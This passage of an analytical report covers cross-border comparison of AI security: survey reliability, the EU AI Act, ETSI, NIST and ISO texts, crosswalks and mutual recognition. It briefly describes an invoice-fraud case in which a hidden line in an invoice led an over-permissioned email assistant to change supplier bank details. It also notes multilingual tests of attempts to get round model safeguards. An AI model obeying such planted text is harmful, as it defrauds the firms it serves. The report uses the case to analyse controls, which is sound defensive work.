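| ManageEngine | 5 | About 300, if split evenly | 8 points |
| Kroll | 10 | 25 to 450 | 9 to 24 points |
| PwC (2025) | 72 | 54 on average | 19 points |
| World Economic Forum | 92 | 9 on average | Over 40 points |
| EY | 128 | Under 7 on average | Over 50 points |

ManageEngine does best on sample size, but its respondents range from small firms to large enterprises, so a different mix of firms in each country could produce a gap in scores. People in the five countries may also have read the questions differently. The World Economic Forum describes widening gaps in preparedness between regions. If its 804 respondents were spread evenly over six regions, chance could explain a 12-point gap between any two.

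None of these surveys appears to come with an equivalence test. That is normal in business research. *The Measurement Invariance of Customer Loyalty and Customer Experience* reports that even the standard customer surveys used in every industry have had little such testing. Scores based on laws and public documents have no sampling error, but assessors still have to decide what counts as a rule in each country.

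EY's main result places 36% of assets in a "vulnerability zone", meaning that their visibility and protection are both below the survey average. If every firm improved by the same amount, the average would rise too and the share would stay at 36%. The figure can therefore show which sectors lag behind others in the same survey, but not whether firms in one country are safe.

Kroll also reports that 89% of organisations with very low security maturity had an AI-related incident within two years, against 54% of those with very high maturity. Combining countries could create this gap even if maturity made no difference in any of them, because people in one country might both rate themselves more harshly and admit incidents more readily. Kroll could check this by calculating the relationship among its 450 US respondents alone.

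Comparisons within a country are already more reliable. The 25-point gap between the largest companies in KPMG's survey and the rest is about twice what chance could explain, and both groups answered the same questionnaire under the same national law.

### What a defensible comparison has to report

Researchers comparing firms in Japan and Britain could ask whether a person must approve any change that an AI agent makes to payment details. This is better than asking how prepared firms feel, because an inspector can check the answer. King and colleagues warn that concrete questions give more reliable answers but not always more valid ones. For example, a firm could answer yes even if its clerk approves every request without reading it.

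Researchers should define the same population in both countries, such as private firms with at least 50 employees that use AI agents, and say what share of all firms it covers. They should state how they found the firms, how many they invited, how many answered and what jobs the respondents held. Readers also need the exact wording in both languages, the dates of the survey and the reporting duties in force at the time. For any scale of confidence or maturity, researchers should publish the vignettes or the results of the equivalence test, including any failures.

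Analysts should report the results for each size class, with the number of firms in each, followed by the national figures before and after standardisation. Inspecting a few dozen randomly chosen firms in each country would show whether a yes answer is equally reliable in both.

If, after all this, 34% of 400 Japanese firms and 29% of 400 British firms had the control, the gap would be 5 points with a margin of error of 6.4 points. The researchers should report no clear difference and should not rank the two countries.

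## Does a security requirement or assessment from one jurisdiction count in another?

A regulator or buyer could compare Japanese and British firms by the security requirements they have met, instead of surveying the firms. This works if both firms have passed the same assessment, or if each country accepts the other's assessment. Neither is common yet for AI security. The main texts on securing AI cover largely the same subjects, but they differ in who has to follow them and what a firm has to show. ISO/IEC 42001 is the only text below with an established system of certificates that a company can show to buyers abroad.

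### The main texts and their legal force

| Text | Whom it addresses | Force | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Binding | Applies from December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Binding | Applies since August 2025 |
| UK code of practice | Developers, operators and data custodians | Voluntary | Published in January 2025 |
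| ETSI EN 304 223 | The same groups | Voluntary | Adopted in December 2025 |
| NIST's AI profile | Any organisation | Voluntary | Preliminary draft |
| China's generative AI measures | Services open to the public | Binding | In force since August 2023 |
| China's GB/T 45654 | The same services | Recommended | In effect since November 2025 |
| Singapore's guidelines | Owners of AI systems | Voluntary | Published in October 2024 |
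| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation that builds or uses AI | Voluntary, with certificates | Published in December 2023 |

Under the EU AI Act, providers (companies that develop an AI system and put it on the market) must protect high-risk systems against poisoned data and models, inputs that attackers craft to cause errors, and breaches of confidentiality, according to the European Commission's *Article 15*. This duty was due to apply from August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus has moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or border control, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, the date is 2 August 2028, according to DLA Piper.

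The law firm Cooley attributes the delay mainly to the harmonised standards not being ready. These are technical standards that the Commission has requested and then listed in the EU's Official Journal. The law presumes that a firm following one meets the matching legal duty. Without them, firms would have had no finished benchmark for proving compliance.

*Article 55* covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm across the whole EU market. Their developers must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Until a harmonised standard exists, they may rely on a code of practice to show compliance. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The AI Office's full enforcement role was due to start a year later, and ComplexDiscovery reported that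 the amendments did not change that date.

Britain's code has spread furthest beyond its own jurisdiction. The government published DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* in January 2025 and submitted it to ETSI as the basis for an international standard. The code is voluntary (Long, Blythe and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026). By December 2025 ETSI had turned it into a full European standard, and techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) reported that the government would soon update its own code to match.

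National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the ETSI standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicted with it. Estonia adopted it at the end of 2025, and Serbia, which is not in the EU, in March 2026. But Estonia's catalogue lists no directive or regulation beside the standard, so it seems not to be a harmonised standard for the AI Act. If so, a firm that follows it gets no presumption of meeting Article 15. The Commission asked two other European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the harmonised standards.

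In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is adapting its general cybersecurity framework to AI in a document called a profile. It published a preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), in December 2025 and planned a fuller draft for 2026. In mid-November the project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that regulators and plaintiffs could come to treat the text, even as a draft, as the benchmark for reasonable care.

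China combines binding measures on generative AI with national standards. GB/T standards are recommended, but a firm that wants to launch a chatbot has good reason to follow GB/T 45654 because it covers much of what the regulator assesses. Much of that standard concerns the content a model may learn from and produce, so "security" there includes matters that European lawmakers mostly handle in other laws. An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, also added a general article on AI.

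The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore published guidelines on securing AI systems, with a companion guide, in October 2024. They are voluntary, but operators of critical infrastructure must earn the Cyber Trust mark, which has covered AI security since 2025.

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, such as policies, risk assessments and regular reviews. Each firm chooses controls from an annex based on its own risks and must justify the ones it leaves out. Security is one of several concerns the standard covers, so a certificate would be weak evidence that an email assistant like Aldermoor's can't change a supplier's bank details.

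### One requirement in three texts

Every text on the list relates to who can access a model and its data. Comparing Article 15, ETSI's standard and NIST's draft shows how similar the texts are.

| | Article 15 | ETSI's standard | NIST's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | The provider | Developers and operators, with data custodians for some duties | Whoever applies it |
| People's access | Resilience against "unauthorised third parties" | Review access controls and choose measures to secure interfaces, models, data and pipelines | Limit access to authorised users, with the least privilege they need |
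| The AI system's own access | No explicit rule | Only the permissions it needs to function, after a risk assessment | The same, plus a unique and traceable identity |
| Model weights | Protected only indirectly | "Proportionate protections" if confidential | As sensitive as the data the model has learned from or can reach |
| Evidence | Technical documentation and a conformity assessment | Records and logs; a separate guide covers assessment | None fixed; pointers to other catalogues of controls |

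In Aldermoor's invoice fraud, the assistant worked under a clerk's login and could edit every field in the supplier database. ETSI's rule on permissions would have forbidden that access, because the assistant didn't need it to summarise mail or update addresses. NIST's rule on identity would have put the assistant's name in the log instead of the clerk's. A firm could satisfy the ETSI provisions on access and logging and still be unable to tell whether the clerk or the assistant made the change, because ETSI asks operators to log "system and user actions" but doesn't explicitly require each AI system to have its own account.

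Article 15 of the AI Act would probably not have applied, since the assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk. If it had, it would have covered the hidden line in the invoice, which was an outsider's attempt to alter the system's output. But the duty would have fallen on Pellworth, which made the assistant, although Aldermoor had set the permissions. ETSI matches its roles to the Act's only loosely. Its developers "can be" providers, and its system operators can be deployers, or also providers if they change the system. A lawyer can therefore match two requirements correctly and still assign the duty to the wrong company.

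The requirements also differ in how they cover insiders. A disgruntled employee with a valid password is not obviously an "unauthorised third party", but least privilege, which ETSI and NIST both require in some form, limits what that employee can access.

None of the three texts sets a measurable level of protection. A developer at RAND's SL2 and another at SL4 could both claim to meet the terms "appropriate" and "proportionate", or "adequate" in Article 55. A passage of the Act's explanatory text, reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 115*, helps a little by extending the duty across the model's life and mentioning theft, leaks and controls on physical access, but it doesn't name the attackers that a developer should be able to stop. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, analysed both articles against machine learning research and found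 shortcomings in the wording, which they hope the coming standards will fix.

In an ETSI standard, "shall" marks a requirement for claiming to follow the standard, and "should" marks a recommendation. Operators *shall* keep logs but only *should* analyse them. Aldermoor had a log but no alert when the bank details changed, so it could have claimed to meet the ETSI provision on the day of the fraud.

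### What a crosswalk can promise

A crosswalk is a table that matches the requirements of one standard or law to those of another. Standards bodies produce many of them. ETSI (2025) mapped the AI Act onto its own work programme, and NIST and a Singaporean regulator published a crosswalk between their general AI frameworks in 2023. NIST's draft includes a crosswalk that lists related controls from other catalogues beside each outcome.

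Here is how part of one might look for access to AI systems.

| ETSI provision | NIST outcome | Match | What Aldermoor could reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the AI system only the permissions it needs | Least privilege for AI agents | Close | Permission settings, with the reason for each |
| Protect training and test data from unauthorised access | Protect stored data | Partial, because NIST also covers corruption and loss | Access lists, but not proof of backups |
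| Log system and user actions | Unique, traceable identity for AI systems | Partial | Logs, if the assistant has its own account |
| Limit how fast outside customers can query a model | None among the outcomes on access | None | Nothing here |

This would save Aldermoor work, because it could collect its permission settings once for two assessments and use the table to see where to look for the rest. But the crosswalk doesn't establish that a firm which meets one text meets the other. Many published crosswalks make this hard to see because they have a column for each text but none for how closely the requirements match. A row that links "access control" to "access control" correctly shows that both texts cover the subject, but it may be no help in comparing what they require.

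Crosswalks also can't be safely combined to match standards that haven't been compared directly. Suppose one standard requires a yearly review of staff passwords, a second requires firms to "manage access", and a third requires a locked server room. An analyst could reasonably match the first to the second and the second to the third. Combining those two tables would then wrongly match the password review to the locked server room.

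Some legal concepts in one jurisdiction have no direct equivalent in another. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison by Gomez and others of the EU's rules on reporting AI incidents with California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models. California's duties apply to "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", and neither term has a direct equivalent in the EU. A company subject to both laws will need a separate procedure for each to decide when to report, even if it has mapped their requirements against each other.

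Crosswalks go out of date as the texts they compare are revised, so a usable one needs the version and date of both texts on every row. The ETSI standard went through a technical specification and a draft before its current version, and NIST's profile will change again. NIST also plans to rewrite its guidance on incident response, possibly with separate parts for cyberattacks on AI and for harm from misuse or malfunction, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Terminology changes too. The Trump administration now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, and NIST's project page has adopted the term, but the draft it links to still has "Artificial Intelligence" in the title. Software that matches requirements by keyword would miss the connection.

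### How one country comes to accept another's assessment

Suppose Pellworth, the British software company, wants to show a German customer that it manages AI properly. It hires a certification company to audit it against ISO/IEC 42001. The certification company should have passed a check by a national accreditation body, which in Britain is UKAS. Since 2025 a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set out what auditors of AI management need to know and do. The auditor examines Pellworth's records, interviews staff and issues a certificate stating which parts of the business it covers. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a lighter check each year.

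The German customer can rely on the certificate to some extent even though it has never heard of the auditor, because accreditation bodies inspect one another and agree to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent. The customer should check that the agreement covers this standard and that the certificate covers the email assistant, not only, say, Pellworth's payroll software.

All of this is voluntary, and whether a regulator accepts a certificate depends on the law. Suppose Aldermoor builds an AI system to price life insurance in Ireland, a use the AI Act classes as high-risk. From December 2027, Aldermoor would assess the system itself, as most makers of stand-alone high-risk systems may, and its signed declaration would be valid throughout the EU. Even a thorough audit by a British company would not have that legal effect, although Aldermoor could include the findings in its technical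 file.

When the Act requires an outside assessor, it must be a "notified body" designated by an EU country. A body in a non-EU country can do the assessment only if the EU has an agreement with that country. The EU's trade deal with Britain contains no general agreement of this kind. A system certified under an approved EU cybersecurity scheme can also be presumed to meet the security requirements of Article 15, but only those the certificate covers.

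Governments use two forms of mutual recognition, in which one jurisdiction accepts assessments or certificates issued in another. Usually, each government accepts the other's assessors. A laboratory in Japan, for example, may test a product against European rules, so the maker doesn't need a second laboratory, but the product must still meet both sets of rules. Less often, each government accepts the other's certificates, and the product has to meet only one set of rules. Singapore has done this with Finland, Germany and South Korea for security labels on smart home devices.

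Reusing evidence from one country's assessment in another can save a lot of money. Suppose Pellworth sells in five countries and an assessment in each costs £40,000, of which £25,000 goes on evidence that would be the same everywhere and £15,000 on local rules. If all five countries accepted the same evidence, Pellworth would pay for it only once and save £100,000 of the £200,000 total.

| Arrangement | Total cost for five countries |
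|---|---|
| Five separate assessments | £200,000 |
| Shared evidence, separate decisions | £100,000 |
| One certificate valid everywhere | £40,000 |

No government appears to have signed an agreement to accept another's security assessments of AI systems. One obstacle is that officials first need an agreed way to assess a system. ETSI has a companion document on judging conformity with its standard, but techUK described it as still in development in January 2026.

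A second obstacle is that AI systems change. Pellworth could swap the model behind its assistant a week after the audit. ETSI (2026) has published a method for automated, continuing assessment because it considers audits at a single point in time no longer enough for such systems. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose that audits of the most capable models state the conditions under which their findings hold, and that the findings lapse automatically when those conditions change. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a fresh review. They also want an accreditation programme for auditors, with tiers and specialities, and an overseer that could withdraw accreditation. A foreign regulator that accepts these audits will need to learn that a finding has lapsed as quickly as the home regulator does, so a paper certificate won't be enough.

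### What national institutes have learned by testing together

National AI institutes have made more progress on joint testing than governments have on recognising each other's certificates. Several institutes belong to what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which published the results of two joint exercises in 2025.

In one exercise, the members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as privacy, crime and attempts to get round the models' safeguards. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others. The marking method, in which a second AI model judged the answers and people checked its judgements, was also more reliable in some languages. An institute in Kenya therefore has good reason to retest a model that an institute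 in an English-speaking country has passed.

The other exercise was the test of AI agents that AISI described in July 2025. Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain took part. Singapore led the parts on leaks and fraud, and Britain led the part on cyberattacks. The members concentrated on how to run such tests and deliberately said little about how the models scored, because methods for testing agents were still immature. It was probably right to work on the methods first, but the exercise gave regulators nothing they could accept or reject.

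In 2026 the British and American institutes reached a joint verdict on the hacking ability of China's Kimi K3. Evidently, two institutes that trust each other and share a method can agree on an assessment. But the verdict covered what the model could do for an attacker, not whether a firm that uses the model is safe from attack.

Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in the twenty jurisdictions they studied had no authority to act on its findings. Outside the EU, none of those jurisdictions requires developers to have their models evaluated. The World Internet Conference wants countries to coordinate their evaluations so that the evidence can be compared and reviewed. Its own assessment suggests that this is some way off, since only seven of 24 countries reached the top tiers for sharing risk information and holding exercises across borders.

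A country can also accept an assessment informally, without a treaty, as Singapore did when it relied on evaluations of Mythos that others had published. This may be the most useful form of recognition available to a small country. It depends mainly on the testing institute publishing enough detail, such as the model version, the safeguards in place and the budget for each attempt.

### Common rules or separate checks

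The AI Standards Hub, a British project that helps organisations use AI standards, expects the ETSI standard to give organisations a common baseline for purchasing and make audit evidence easier to produce. Small suppliers such as Pellworth have the most to gain, because they may not be able to afford five assessments as a large developer can. Buyers such as Aldermoor would also benefit, because if every supplier is assessed against the same requirements, they can compare suppliers without learning five countries' rules.

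It is disputed whether common rules will spread without a treaty. Schwab and colleagues report Christoph's argument that firms can comply with AI rules differently in each market. A company can keep one model and give European customers full documentation and everyone else the minimum, which costs little because the main expense is building the model. Data protection rules, by contrast, required firms to rebuild their systems, and firms then had no reason to keep a weaker version for other countries. Iradukunda argued in 2025 that signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models will find it cheaper to apply its measures worldwide, because the measures apply to the model itself.

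Whether a security requirement or assessment from one jurisdiction counts in another probably depends on the control. Protection for model weights is hard to vary by country. A developer that protects its master copy well enough for the AI Office has also protected it for customers in Singapore, provided that no less protected copy is stored elsewhere. Developers can more easily vary logs, permissions and notices of flaws, so Pellworth could give German customers full logs and British ones none.

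The case for separate assessment is that laws and threats differ. A Chinese assessor may check a chatbot's answers for forbidden content, which no European regulator wants, and a certificate that combined this check with protection against intruders would be of little use abroad. A port that foreign intelligence services have already targeted needs tests that would be a waste of money for a chain of garages.

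National security is the hardest limit on recognition across jurisdictions. Under the Common Criteria agreement, some 30 countries recognise each other's security certificates for ordinary IT products, but only at the lower levels of assurance, and members may decline a certificate when the product will protect classified information. Governments have even less reason to rely on one another for AI. The US can't hand over the results of its classified tests for others to check, and its June directive on two Anthropic models would, according to the company, have shut out even the foreign staff of Britain's AISI. A regulator that relies on another country's assessments also runs the risk that the country will stop providing them.

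Repeated checks can be worth paying for. If each assessor misses a fifth of serious flaws, two who work independently will both miss only one in 25. The benefit is smaller if they use the same checklist, because they will tend to miss the same things, and neither would have asked about the assistant's login if the checklist left it out. Under full recognition, a supplier whose certificate counts in five countries can get it from whichever of the five is most lenient.

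Sharing evidence but keeping decisions separate, as in the middle row of the cost table, seems the best fit for most AI systems in business use. Permission settings, logs and test results mean much the same in Leeds and Osaka, and an assessor in one can check them for a regulator in the other. Each regulator would still decide how much risk to accept, and could add its own tests for hospitals or power grids. The cost in the example would halve, and regulators would need to trust foreign assessors to be honest but would not have to rely on a foreign government's judgement.

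Firms can start extending security requirements across borders without waiting for governments. Under ETSI's standard, a developer or operator that uses an outside provider has to carry out due diligence and should ensure that the provider also follows the standard. If Aldermoor's contract requires Pellworth to follow the standard, Pellworth has to comply wherever it is based, and so do Pellworth's suppliers if it passes the clause on to them.
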